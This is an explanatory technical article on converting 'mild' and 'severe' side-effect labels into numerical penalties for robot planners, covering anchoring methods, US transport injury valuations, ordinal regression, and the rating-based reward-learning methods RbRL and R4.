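Weng's main proposal in 2011 keeps all three properties and therefore does produce numbers, but the designer supplies an example instead of choosing them directly. The designer picks a reference, such as an acceptable path, and counts its labels. The planner then maximises how often its own labels are better than the reference's. With "none" as the neutral label, Weng's formula sets the mild penalty to the number of mild effects in the reference, and the severe penalty to the number of mild and severe effects together. The ratio is therefore

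s/m = 1 + (severe effects in the reference) / (mild effects in the reference).

A reference with equal numbers of mild and severe effects gives a ratio of 2, the same as penalties of 5 and 10. Penalties of 1 and 10 would need a reference with nine severe effects for every mild one, but people asked for an acceptable path would presumably choose one with few severe effects or none. If the reference has mild effects but no severe ones, the ratio is 1, and the planner treats all breakages as equally bad. Weng acknowledged in 2012 that the method replaces the difficulty of choosing numbers with that of choosing a reference. An acceptable path may be easier to describe than a ratio, but the designers would still need to measure the ratio independently to know whether they had picked the right path.

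## How can severity labels be turned into numerical penalties?

A designer can choose the penalties for "mild" and "severe" directly, set them relative to a quantity with a known value, estimate them from how raters distribute their labels, or infer them from how people judge several effects together. Each method requires an assumption beyond the labels themselves. Some methods give only the ratio of the severe penalty s to the mild penalty m, which is enough for a task-first planner but not for a weighted sum.

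| Method | What people provide | Main assumption | What the designer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assignment | labels only | the chosen spacing matches the harm | both penalties |
| Outside anchor | a cost, a delay or a break-even risk | the anchor measures the same harm | both penalties, or the ratio from a risk |
| Ordinal regression | many labels, some of them inconsistent | raters' errors follow a known pattern | differences in harm, without a zero |
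| Bundles | judgements of several effects at once | separate harms add up | a range for the ratio |

### Choosing the numbers directly

The early planners use equally spaced penalties of 0, 5 and 10, so the step from "none" to "mild" adds as much as the step from "mild" to "severe". With three labels, equal spacing always penalizes a severe effect twice as much as a mild one. If the designer inserts "moderate" between them and spaces the four labels equally, the penalty for a severe effect becomes three times the penalty for a mild one, even though the effects themselves are the same.

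Some evidence suggests that people treat the points of a numbered scale as roughly equally spaced. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked 1,127 people in the US and UK to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. The respondents then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart the eleven points had seemed when they answered. The sliders started at random positions to avoid suggesting equal gaps.

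The researchers scored each answer by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by the largest standard deviation possible. A score of 0 means equal gaps, and a score of 1 means a single gap takes up the whole scale. After corrections for low effort and for people who had meant to make the gaps equal, the average was 0.17 among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks. About 36% said they had meant to make the gaps equal. Very few people scored above 0.5. In a separate test, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported their actual height. Comparing the two gave a score of 0.14.

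For three labels, the score is |2m/s − 1|, where m is the penalty for a mild effect and s is the penalty for a severe one. Penalties of 5 and 10 score 0, while penalties of 1 and 10 score 0.8. A score of 0.17 corresponds to a severe effect that is between 1.7 and 2.4 times as bad as a mild one. So if people used severity labels the way they use a satisfaction scale, 5 and 10 would be a reasonable guess. But people are more likely to think in equal steps when they see the printed numbers 0 to 10 than when they see the words "mild" and "severe."

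### Anchoring labels to money, time or risk

The most obvious way to set the penalties is by repair cost. If a vase knocked over on carpet usually survives with a chip that costs $10 to repair, and one knocked over on hard floor costs $40 to replace, the second penalty is four times the first. These costs are easy to look up, but they leave out losses that matter to the owner and that a shop doesn't charge for, such as the sentimental value of an heirloom. To combine the penalties with the robot's travel time, the designer also has to decide what a minute of that time is worth in dollars.

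The designer can measure severity as delay by asking how many extra moves the owner would accept to prevent each kind of breakage. If the owner answers 4 moves for carpet and 20 for hard floor, the penalties are 4 and 20. These numbers need no conversion because the planner's unit is also moves.

The designer can use a gamble to find the ratio without any outside unit. The owner chooses between certainly breaking a vase on carpet and taking a 50% chance of breaking one on hard floor, with no damage otherwise. If the owner prefers the certain breakage, the designer lowers the probability and asks again, until the owner finds the two options equally bad. An owner who is indifferent at 20% regards the severe effect as five times as bad as the mild one, by the break-even formula p = m/s. The method assumes that people weigh harms by their probabilities. An owner who dislikes gambling will choose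 the certain breakage more often, which will lead the designer to overestimate how much worse the owner considers the severe effect.

The designer can check the answers to the gamble and the delay question against each other. Delay answers of 4 and 20 moves imply a break-even risk of 4/20, or 20%, in the gamble. If the owner is indifferent at 5% instead, the answers are inconsistent, and the designer should find out why before using either.

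### How the US government prices six levels of injury

The US Department of Transportation has to convert severity labels into numbers whenever it weighs the cost of a safety rule against the injuries it would prevent. It starts from the *value of a statistical life*, which it derives from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives the example of someone who would pay $1,000 to reduce their annual risk of death by one in 10,000, which implies a value of a statistical life of $10 million. The department assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to the risk, but acknowledges that this stops being true once the payments take up a large part of a person's income.

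The Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, under its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). Analysts multiply this value by a fraction for each level of the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors and crash researchers use to grade injuries. The fractions below come from the *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), which covers truck and bus crashes. The example injuries come from the Federal Aviation Administration's *Treatment of the Values of Life and Injury in Economic Analysis*.

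| Level | Example | Fraction of a death | Value at $14.2 million | Fraction under equal spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | sprained finger | 0.003 | $43,000 | 0.167 |
| 2, moderate | amputated finger | 0.047 | $667,000 | 0.333 |
| 3, serious | crushed hand | 0.105 | $1.49 million | 0.500 |
| 4, severe | ruptured spleen | 0.266 | $3.78 million | 0.667 |
| 5, critical | severed spinal cord | 0.593 | $8.42 million | 0.833 |
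| 6, unsurvivable | death | 1 | $14.2 million | 1 |

Under equal spacing, six sprained fingers would count as much as a death, whereas it takes 333 under the official fractions. The ratios between official steps also vary, since a moderate injury counts about 16 times as much as a minor one, but a serious injury only about twice as much as a moderate one. On Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, with "no injury" at zero, the official spacing scores about 0.41, more than twice the average for life satisfaction. Equal spacing is therefore a poor default for labels that range from a nuisance to a catastrophe, though it does less damage on a scale where even the worst label describes a broken vase.

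The department wanted to derive the fractions from willingness to pay as well, but it had no such estimates for the whole range of injuries. It used *quality-adjusted life years* instead, which count a year in poor health as less than a year in perfect health. The fraction for a serious injury is 0.105 because such injuries take away, on average, about a tenth of the victim's remaining quality-adjusted life, with future years discounted at 4%.

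The fractions determine how injuries compare with one another, and the value of a statistical life determines how much money is worth spending to prevent them. That value has risen from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025, while the fractions in the 2025 crash methodology are the same as in the 2016 guidance. A designer could likewise set the ratio between mild and severe penalties once, then adjust a single multiplier for an owner who wants the task done faster.

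Cases with the same label can also vary a lot in severity, which a single number hides. Aviation accident reports often distinguish only minor, serious and fatal injuries, so the FAA gives "serious" a fraction of 0.253, the simple average for levels 2 to 5. The fractions for those levels range from 0.047 to 0.593, and a simple average is right only if the four levels are equally common. If 70% of the injuries were at level 2, 20% at level 3, 7% at level 4 and 3% at level 5, the correct average would be 0.09. The right penalty for a label therefore depends on which cases people apply it to, and it may need to change if a robot moves to a house with more expensive vases.

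The Department of Transportation's experience is also a reason to be careful with gambles. The department reports that surveys about hypothetical risks have not consistently shown that people would pay proportionally more to avoid larger risks. It relies instead on nine studies of the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs. A robot's owner may well give the same answer when asked about a 1% and a 2% chance of a broken vase, so it seems wiser to ask about several larger probabilities.

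### Estimating harm from the spread of labels

*Ordinal regression* needs no anchor. It estimates how far apart effects are from how often raters give them different labels. The model assumes that each effect has some underlying harm h on a continuous scale, and that a rater perceives this harm with a random error. The rater then picks a label by checking which thresholds the perceived harm exceeds. If we number the labels from the least harmful upwards and write θⱼ for the threshold just above label j, then

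P(label at most j) = logistic(θⱼ − h), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose that the threshold between "none" and "mild" is 0, the threshold between "mild" and "severe" is 2, and an effect has a harm of 1. Then:

- P(none) = logistic(0 − 1) = 0.27.
- P(none or mild) = logistic(2 − 1) = 0.73.
- P(mild) = 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46.
- P(severe) = 1 − 0.73 = 0.27.

The harm lies exactly halfway between the thresholds, so raters are as likely to err in one direction as in the other. The probabilities shift as the harm changes:

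| Harm | None | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.73 |

In practice, the designer starts with the labels, and a program finds the harms and thresholds that make them most probable. The harm can also be a function of features, for instance one amount for breaking a vase plus a further amount if the floor is hard.

The software guide *Cumulative Link Models with the R package ordinal* credits the logistic version to Peter McCullagh, who described it in 1980. It is usually called the *proportional odds model* because a change in harm multiplies the odds at every threshold by the same factor. Raising the harm by 2 divides both the odds of "none" and the odds of "none or mild" by e², about 7.4. Designers can check whether their data fit this pattern. If a hard floor makes "severe" much more common but leaves "none" as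 common as before, the model is wrong for those raters.

### A unit made of rater error and an arbitrary zero

The full formula divides by a noise level c, giving logistic((θⱼ − h)/c). Doubling every harm h, every threshold θⱼ and c leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels can't determine c. Statisticians therefore set c to 1. Harm is then measured in units of rater noise, and two effects are far apart on the scale when raters rarely confuse them.

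The model needs some disagreement among ratings to measure the distance between severities. If everyone always calls a breakage on carpet mild and a breakage on hard floor severe, any large gap between the two fits the labels about equally well, and the estimated gap grows without limit. The model's unit also has no fixed relation to moves or dollars, so a planner that adds penalties to movement costs still needs an outside reference to convert it.

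The zero point is arbitrary too, because adding the same number to every harm and every threshold leaves every θⱼ − h unchanged. If the model scores a breakage on carpet at 1 and one on hard floor at 3, the second seems three times as bad. Adding 1 to every harm and threshold makes the scores 2 and 4, and the second then seems only twice as bad. Ordinal regression therefore produces only an interval scale, but the planner needs harmless moves to score zero.

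Adding harmless moves to the graded cases and subtracting their estimated harm from everything else probably wouldn't solve the problem. Raters will presumably always label a move across an empty cell "none", so its estimated harm falls without limit, for the same reason that the gap above grew without limit.

One gamble is enough to locate the harmless point, z, on the severity scale. If an owner is indifferent between a certain effect at 1 and a 20% chance of an effect at 3, then (1 − z)/(3 − z) = 0.2, so z = 0.5. The penalties are then 0.5 and 2.5, a ratio of 5. This assumes that distances measured by rater confusion also measure how much people mind the effects, which the labels don't guarantee.

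### Bond and Lang's objection

Economists who study happiness rely on this kind of model, but Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that answers such as "very happy" and "not too happy" almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. The hidden scale behind the answers can be stretched unevenly without changing any answer, and this can reverse which group has the higher average.

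The same severity labels can be consistent with opposite rankings of two robots. Suppose the harm h of a steady robot's side effects follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while an erratic robot's has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 2. The erratic robot does less harm on average. Now suppose people's dislike of a side effect grows as e^h, so each further unit of harm multiplies it by about 2.7. If we apply the same function to the thresholds between labels, every side effect keeps its label. But the average of e^h is e^(mean + variance/2), which is e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 for the steady robot and e^2.5 ≈ 12.2 for the erratic one. The erratic robot now ranks as worse, because its rare, very harmful side effects dominate the average.

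A gentler stretch would be enough. If dislike grows as e^(ch), the averages are equal when c is

2 × (difference in means) / (difference in variances) = 2 × 0.5/3 = 1/3,

and the erratic robot is worse for any larger c. Only groups with exactly equal variances are safe from such a reversal. In an empirical appendix that they issued under the same title in 2018, Bond and Lang applied the method to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. They reversed all nine. Where the data allowed, they also tested whether different groups used the same thresholds, and rejected this every time.

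Some comparisons hold however the numbers assigned to the labels are spaced, as long as the labels stay in order. Kaiser and Lepinteur use a condition from earlier work by Kaiser and Vendrik: a difference between two groups can't change sign if it has the same sign at every threshold. For severity labels, this amounts to the dominance test.

Other replies concern how much stretching of the scale is plausible. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021) argue in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?* that people use such scales roughly linearly. In German survey data, they found sign reversals impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic variables. Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Some stretching could reverse the sign of about 60% of them, but stretching no stronger than their slider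 experiment supports could reverse only 25%. Almost none of the statistically significant estimates on which the papers based their conclusions were reversible within that limit.

Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the relative sizes of effects were much more fragile than their signs. For example, the amount of income that would make up for unemployment varied substantially even under mild stretching of the rating scale. A researcher who wants to know whether unemployment makes people unhappy needs only the sign, but a robot designer needs the ratio of severe to mild harm, which is the same kind of trade-off as the income figure.

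Kaiser and Lepinteur also mention two ways around the problem. One is to compare medians, because stretching the scale can't change their order, though medians miss rare breakages. The other, proposed by Liu and Netzer, is to use response times. People decide faster when a case is far from a threshold, so a rater who answers "severe" immediately has probably seen something much worse than one who hesitates. Response times would help a designer distinguish between cases with the same label without extra effort from the rater, provided that the interface records them and the rater isn't distracted.

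### An exoskeleton that learns from four labels

Engineers have used ordinal regression to teach a machine which of its movements people find uncomfortable. They built on Chu and Ghahramani's work. *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression* (2005) replaced the fixed formula for harm with a *Gaussian process*, a flexible model that assumes similar cases have similar values and provides an uncertainty estimate for each case. It is useful when nobody knows in advance how the features combine.

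*ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to Atalante, a motorised exoskeleton that walks for people with paralysed legs. Each gait was one of 1,750 combinations of four features: step length, step duration, and how far the pelvis rolled and pitched. The wearer tried one gait at a time and rated it "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good". "Very bad" meant that the wearer felt unsafe or so uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat the gait. After each gait except the first, the wearer could also say whether it was better than the previous one.

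The algorithm used both comparisons and labels to estimate how much the wearer liked each gait. A comparison carries at most one bit of information and a choice among four labels at most two, but only a comparison can separate two gaits with the same label. For the next trial, the algorithm chose the gait expected to yield the most information, after excluding any predicted to be very bad. It kept a gait as a candidate if the estimate plus a margin for uncertainty was above the lowest threshold. This rule is optimistic, since an unfamiliar gait can remain a candidate even when its estimate is below the threshold. Li and colleagues considered this acceptable because an occasional bad gait is tolerable, as an occasional chipped vase would be, whereas methods designed for catastrophic failures must avoid unknown cases.

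In simulations, the algorithm learned to avoid the worst region, and a stricter rule reduced its visits there without making its predictions elsewhere less accurate. The engineers then tested it on three people without disabilities, who each tried 30 gaits for training and 10 more to check the predictions. Most predictions were within one label of the wearer's answer, after the wearers had tried less than 2% of the possible gaits. That standard is lenient, because a program that always predicted "neutral" would be within one label of every answer except "very bad", and the engineers had left out the gaits they expected to be rated "very bad". The estimates were perhaps more useful for comparing people. All three wearers disliked the gaits with the least pelvis roll and pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration.

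Li and colleagues set the thresholds and the noise level in advance, because estimating them during learning can take a great deal of computation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the spacing between labels can be learned from the labels themselves. In effect, the method combined ordinal regression with direct assignment, since the designer chose how wide each label was and the wearer's answers determined where each gait fell. Li and colleagues also reported that the labels were very noisy, possibly because wearers' answers depended on their experience and on the order of the gaits.

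### Judging several effects at once

People can reveal the ratio between severe and mild harm by judging bundles of effects. Suppose an owner thinks that breaking three vases on carpet is worse than breaking one on hard floor, but that breaking two on carpet is better. If harms add up, then 3m > s and 2m < s, so

2 < s/m < 3.

The designer can narrow the range for s/m by comparing larger bundles. If five mild breakages are worse than two severe ones, then 5m > 2s and s/m is below 2.5. Otherwise it is at least 2.5. In general, comparing *a* mild effects with *b* severe ones shows whether s/m is below a/b. The designer can also include delay, for instance by comparing one mild breakage with seven extra moves, to set the size of the penalties as well as their ratio.

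The questions involve no probabilities, so an owner's dislike of gambling doesn't distort the answers. They can also be used to check the gamble method. If an owner's answers put the ratio between 2 and 3, the break-even risk should be between 33% and 50%. If the same owner would rather break a vase on carpet for certain than take a 20% risk of breaking one on hard floor, the gamble implies a ratio above 5. Either this owner avoids risk for its own sake or the harm of several breakages isn't the sum of the individual harms, and the designer would need to ask further questions to find out which.

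Labels for bundles of effects are less informative than comparisons. Suppose an owner calls two broken vases on carpet "mild" and three "severe". If m is the penalty for one mild effect, the threshold for "severe" is between 2m and 3m. Any single effect the owner calls severe must then be more than twice as bad as a mild one, but it could be a hundred times as bad because the label has no upper limit.

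The weak point is the assumption that harms add up. A second broken vase may bother an owner less than the first because there is already glass to sweep up, but a tenth may make them get rid of the robot. Official guidance also differs on how to count several injuries to one person. In 2016 the Department of Transportation told its analysts to count only the worst injury, whereas the FAA tells its own to add up the values of all the injuries. A person with a crushed hand and an amputated finger counts as 0.105 of a death under the first rule and 0.152 under the second.

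A planner that sums penalties along a route already makes the same assumption, so inferring the ratio from bundles at least doesn't add a new one. The inference is most trustworthy when the bundles resemble what the robot might do. For example, if its routes never break more than three vases, an owner's opinion about breaking ten matters little.

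## How does rating-based reinforcement learning work?

Rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL) learns a reward function from people's ratings of short stretches of behaviour, then trains a policy on that reward. The planners in the vase and rug examples already had a reward for the task and learned only the penalties. An RbRL agent starts with no reward, so it has to learn both what to do and what to avoid from the ratings.

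*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RbRL as an alternative to preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), in which a person watches two clips and picks the better one. If both clips are bad, the person has no way to say so. In RbRL, the person watches one clip at a time and puts it in one of n classes, numbered from 0 (worst) to n − 1 (best). With three classes, the labels might be "bad", "neutral" and "good". For side effects, they would be "severe" (0), "mild" (1) and "none" (2), so a higher number means less harm.

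### Predicting and rescaling returns

A neural network, the *reward model*, predicts a reward r̂(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The predicted return of a segment σ with T steps is the discounted sum

R̂(σ) = r̂(s₁, a₁) + γ r̂(s₂, a₂) + … + γ^(T−1) r̂(s_T, a_T).

A single rating doesn't show which steps in the clip lowered it, but the learner can infer this from many clips. If clips with a breakage consistently get low ratings and otherwise similar clips don't, the network fits the ratings best by giving the breakage a low reward.

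The algorithm then rescales the predicted returns so that they run from 0 to 1:

x(σ) = (R̂(σ) − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

where "lowest" and "highest" are the extreme predicted returns among the rated segments. If these are −20 and 30, a segment with a predicted return of 0 has a rescaled return of 20/50 = 0.4.

Because of the rescaling, multiplying every predicted reward by ten doesn't change x, and neither does adding a constant to the reward for every step, as long as the segments are equally long. The labels therefore can't determine the reward's unit or zero point, just as they couldn't in ordinal regression. But the constant can change the best plan when the task ends at a goal, as in the vase task.

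Rescaling also removes some of the absolute judgement that made ratings appealing, because the best clip so far always has a rescaled return of 1, whether the rater called it "good" or only "neutral".

### Setting the class boundaries

The next step divides the range from 0 to 1 into classes, with boundaries b₀ = 0 ≤ b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ = 1. The algorithm chooses them so that each class contains as many segments as the rater put there. It sorts the rescaled returns from lowest to highest. If the rater put K segments in classes below class i, then boundary bᵢ lies halfway between the Kth return and the next one:

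bᵢ = (x_K + x_(K+1)) / 2.

Suppose a rater has labelled ten clips, three of them "severe", four "mild" and three "none". The reward model currently gives them rescaled returns of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5, 0.65, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. The boundary between "severe" and "mild" is 0.3, halfway between the third and fourth values, and the boundary between "mild" and "none" is 0.7, halfway between the seventh and eighth.

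The rule uses only the number of clips with each label. Early in training, the three lowest returns may well belong to clips that the rater called "none", which later steps must correct. White and colleagues match the counts because people use labels in different proportions. But the proportions also depend on which clips the rater saw, so the boundaries reflect the selection of clips as well as the rater's standards.

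### From a return to class probabilities

Given a segment's rescaled return x, the model's probability that the rater chooses class i is

Q(i) = e^(−k(x − bᵢ)(x − bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ e^(−k(x − bⱼ)(x − bⱼ₊₁)).

The product (x − bᵢ)(x − bᵢ₊₁) is negative when x lies between the boundaries of class i and positive when it lies outside them, so the class that contains x gets the highest probability. The designer chooses k, which stands for how consistently the rater applies the labels. For the clip with a return of 0.4, and with k = 30, the calculation is:

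| Class | (x − bᵢ)(x − bᵢ₊₁) | e^(−30 × product) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (0 to 0.3) | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Mild (0.3 to 0.7) | 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.03 | 2.46 | 0.89 |
| None (0.7 to 1) | (−0.3) × (−0.6) = 0.18 | 0.0045 | 0.002 |

With k = 1, the three probabilities would be 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30, so under the model the rater would choose almost at random among the three labels.

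The formula is easier to compare with ordinal regression when we look at two neighbouring classes. Dividing one probability by the other gives

Q(i + 1) / Q(i) = e^(k(bᵢ₊₂ − bᵢ)(x − bᵢ₊₁)).

Two adjacent classes are equally likely at the boundary between them. The ratio of their probabilities changes faster when the two classes are wide, so under this model raters are more decisive at some boundaries than at others. The proportional odds model, by contrast, assumes the same amount of noise at every threshold.

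White and colleagues say that each class is most probable halfway between its boundaries. In the example, this is true of "mild" but not of the two end classes, because the x² terms in the formula cancel. The probability of "severe" is 0.96 at 0.15, the midpoint of its range, and rises to 0.998 at 0. That seems reasonable, since the worst clip should have the highest probability of being "severe".

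### Fitting the ratings

The last step adjusts the reward model so that the ratings people gave become more probable. It minimises the *cross-entropy* loss

L = −Σ_σ Σᵢ μ_σ(i) ln Q_σ(i),

where μ_σ(i) is 1 if the rater put segment σ in class i and 0 otherwise. Only the probability of the chosen label counts, so the loss for one segment is −ln Q(label). For the clip above, the loss is 0.12 if the rater chose "mild", 2.2 for "severe" and 6.4 for "none". If the label was "none", training will raise the predicted rewards along that clip until its return moves up the scale. The boundaries move too, because the algorithm calculates them from the current predictions.

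An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the predicted rewards. The agent's new behaviour supplies new clips, the rater grades some of them, and the cycle repeats. In their simulated tests, White and colleagues used clips of 50 steps and trained several reward models at once. They requested a rating for the clip whose predicted return varied most among the models, since labelling that clip is likely to be most informative. Their simulated raters gave 1,000 labels for a walking task and 2,000 for a four-legged robot. RbRL did better than PbRL on both tasks with some numbers of rating classes, but not all.

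### R4: learning from ranks

In 2026 Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, replaced the boundaries and probabilities with ranks. Their algorithm, Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4), repeats four steps:

1. Draw one rated trajectory at random from each class.
2. Predict the return of each with the reward model.
3. Rank the returns from 0 for the lowest to n − 1 for the highest.
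4. Compare each trajectory's rank with its rating and calculate the loss.

Since the draw contains exactly one trajectory from each class, a correct ranking reproduces the ratings. The loss is the average squared difference:

L = (1/n) Σ (rank − rating)².

In an example from the paper, three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and their predicted returns put them at ranks 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

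((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 2/3.

Training raises the first trajectory's return and lowers the third's until they swap places, which brings the loss to 0. A single draw gives a noisy signal, so Kharyal and colleagues average over 64 draws per update.

A small change in a trajectory's return usually leaves ordinary ranks unchanged, so they give the training algorithm no useful gradient. R4 instead uses a *differentiable sort*, which gives fractional ranks to returns that are close together. The regularisation strength determines what counts as close. At the strength of 1 that Kharyal and colleagues used, two returns of 2.0 and 2.4 get ranks of 0.3 and 0.7, whereas two returns at least 1 apart get the exact ranks 0 and 1.

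R4 needs no boundaries, so raters can add or merge classes while the agent is learning. In some of Kharyal and colleagues' simulations, a program standing in for the rater used up to 17 classes at first, most of them for poor behaviour, and later merged these into coarser ones.

### Which reward functions the two losses accept

Kharyal and colleagues argue that RbRL can fail to learn the rater's own reward function. They differentiate the cross-entropy loss to argue that it is lowest when each return sits on a boundary of its class or exactly halfway between the two boundaries. Suppose the rater's true reward puts every trajectory slightly above the middle of its class. This reward sorts all the trajectories correctly, but it doesn't minimise the loss, so training will move the model away from it.

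The proof keeps the boundaries fixed, but the problem remains when they move with the returns, as they do in the real algorithm. A small calculation shows this for three clips, one from each severity class, with k = 30. Returns of 0, 0.5 and 1 have the same spacing as penalties of 5 for mild and 10 for severe, and returns of 0, 0.9 and 1 have the same spacing as penalties of 1 and 10.

| Penalties (mild, severe) | Rescaled returns (severe, mild, none) | Boundaries | RbRL loss | R4 loss with exact ranks |
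|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.014 | 0 |
| 1, 10 | 0, 0.9, 1 | 0.45, 0.95 | 0.73 | 0 |

Both rewards order the clips correctly, but the RbRL loss is about 50 times as high for the second. RbRL will favour the evenly spaced reward even if the rater thinks a severe effect is ten times as bad as a mild one. This comes from the shape of the probability formula, not from the labels.

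R4 has a guarantee on this point, which depends on three assumptions:

- The rater has a fixed reward function in mind and sorts trajectories by return without ever making a mistake.
- The reward model is flexible enough to represent that function.
- The differentiable sort returns exact ranks.

A reward function fits the ratings if it always gives higher-rated trajectories higher returns than lower-rated ones. According to the theorem, a reward function minimises R4's loss if and only if it fits the ratings. Kharyal and colleagues call the set of minimising functions complete because it contains every function that fits the ratings, and minimal because it contains no others.

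If a reward function fits, the ranks in every draw match the ratings, so the loss is 0. Conversely, if the loss is 0, the ranks match in every draw. Any two trajectories from different classes can appear in the same draw, so the reward function must put all such pairs in the right order.

A second theorem allows for fractional ranks. If each one is within ε of the exact rank, the result still holds for reward functions with a loss of at most ε², provided that

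ε < √2 / (√n + √2).

The limit on ε comes from the smallest possible mistake, swapping two neighbouring classes. Even with the most favourable rounding, this swap has a loss of 2(1 − ε)²/n, and the condition keeps that above ε². The limit is 0.45 for three classes and 0.31 for ten, so a scale with more classes needs a more accurate sort.

The assumption of error-free ratings is the hardest to accept. In an appendix, Kharyal and colleagues drop it and show that the expected loss for a trajectory is

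(rank − average rating)² + variance of the ratings.

The reward model can't affect the variance, so it does best by matching the average rating. Random rating errors therefore don't change the order, as long as better trajectories get better ratings on average. For example, suppose a rater labels a mildly harmful trajectory "none" 20% of the time, "mild" 60% and "severe" 20%, which averages 1. The same rater labels a severely harmful trajectory "severe" 70% of the time and "mild" 30%, which averages 0.3, so the order is correct. A rater who usually overlooks some kind of severe damage would reverse the order. The derivation also doesn't account for wrong labels changing which trajectories R4 samples together.

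### What determines the distance between classes

R4's theorem also shows that many different reward functions can fit the same ratings. If each rated clip contains at most one breakage, reward functions with penalties of 5 and 10, 1 and 10, or 9 and 10 all fit. These are the scales that made a planner choose differently between three mild effects and one severe effect. The set of fitting functions can be large and still be "minimal" in the sense that no other loss could narrow it without a further assumption, because any function in it might be the rater's own.

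Clips with several effects do narrow the possible ratio of the severe penalty to the mild one. If the rater gives a clip with three mild breakages a better rating than a clip with one severe breakage, then every reward function that fits has 3m < s, where m and s are the penalties for mild and severe effects, as in the comparison of bundles. This works only if the two clips fall in different classes, because R4 draws one trajectory per class and so never compares two clips with the same rating. A designer who wants to infer the ratio from ratings therefore needs clips that contain several effects and a scale with enough classes to separate those clips.

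Training still produces one particular reward function, which depends partly on details unrelated to the rater. The differentiable sort needs gaps of at least 1 between the returns, and Kharyal and colleagues add a small penalty on the square of the predicted rewards to keep them from growing. For three returns with these gaps, the smallest sum of squares comes from −1, 0 and 1, which are equally spaced. R4 may therefore tend towards the same spacing as RbRL, although in a real network the features and starting weights also matter. A designer should check any ratio taken from a learned reward against a gamble or a delay question before using it.

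### How R4 performed in simulation

Kharyal and colleagues first compared R4 with RbRL on a fixed set of ratings, so that only the loss differed. They trained an agent on the true reward of each task, saved its trajectories, and had a program rate them by their true returns. The program divided the trajectories equally among four classes for two of the tasks and six for the third. They then trained a new agent on each learned reward and repeated the process five times. In the table, learning speed is the area under the curve of return against training time.

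| Task | Final return, R4 | Final return, RbRL | p-value, final return | p-value, learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (robot arm) | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Half Cheetah (running) | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

R4 had the higher average in every comparison, and in each task at least one of the two differences was significant at the 5% level. The result for Reacher is weak, however. The paper's text gives p < 0.03 for all three tasks, which doesn't match the 0.040 and 0.053 in its table.

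In a second set of tests, the agents received ratings while they learned. The baselines were RbRL and three PbRL methods, PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. Every method had the same number of labels, and a comparison of two clips counted as one label, so a human would have had to watch twice as many clips for the PbRL methods. The average final returns were:

| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
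| Walker-walk | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker-stand | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah-run | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped-walk | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped-run | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid-stand | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 reached significantly higher final returns than every baseline in four of the six tasks and learned significantly faster in three. They required p < 0.0125 because they made four comparisons per task. The p-values in their appendix support the claim about final returns but not the one about learning speed, for which only Humanoid-stand meets the threshold against all four baselines.

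The p-values for final return also look too small. They match what 50 independent results per method would give, but each method had only five runs, and results from the same run tend to be similar. With five results per method, the p-value for the difference between R4 and QPA in Walker-walk would be about 0.4 instead of 0.005. The gap in Humanoid-stand is large enough to be significant under any reasonable test.

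R4 also used techniques that the baselines didn't, including more frequent feedback early on and its own way of selecting clips. These probably don't explain its lead, because the baselines did no better with the same feedback schedule, and R4 performed about as well without either technique in two of three tasks.

Kharyal and colleagues measured how well the learned rewards ranked trajectories by comparing them with the true rewards, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. R4 scored highest in Walker-walk (0.72) and Humanoid-stand (0.63). In Cheetah-run, R4 scored only 0.60, well below PEBBLE's 0.88, yet R4's agent performed best. So a more accurate ranking doesn't always produce a better policy. The scores also don't measure whether the distances between classes are right.

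Kharyal and colleagues also tested mistaken labels on the pendulum task by randomly moving a share of the trajectories to a neighbouring class. R4 with 80% of the labels at risk of error did about as well as RbRL with 10% at risk. They then tested R4 with ratings from eight people.

### The 2025 variants of RbRL

Several groups modified RbRL before R4 appeared. The simplest approach kept the algorithm and tuned its hyperparameters, the settings designers choose before training. These can matter a good deal, as the example with k = 1 and k = 30 suggests.

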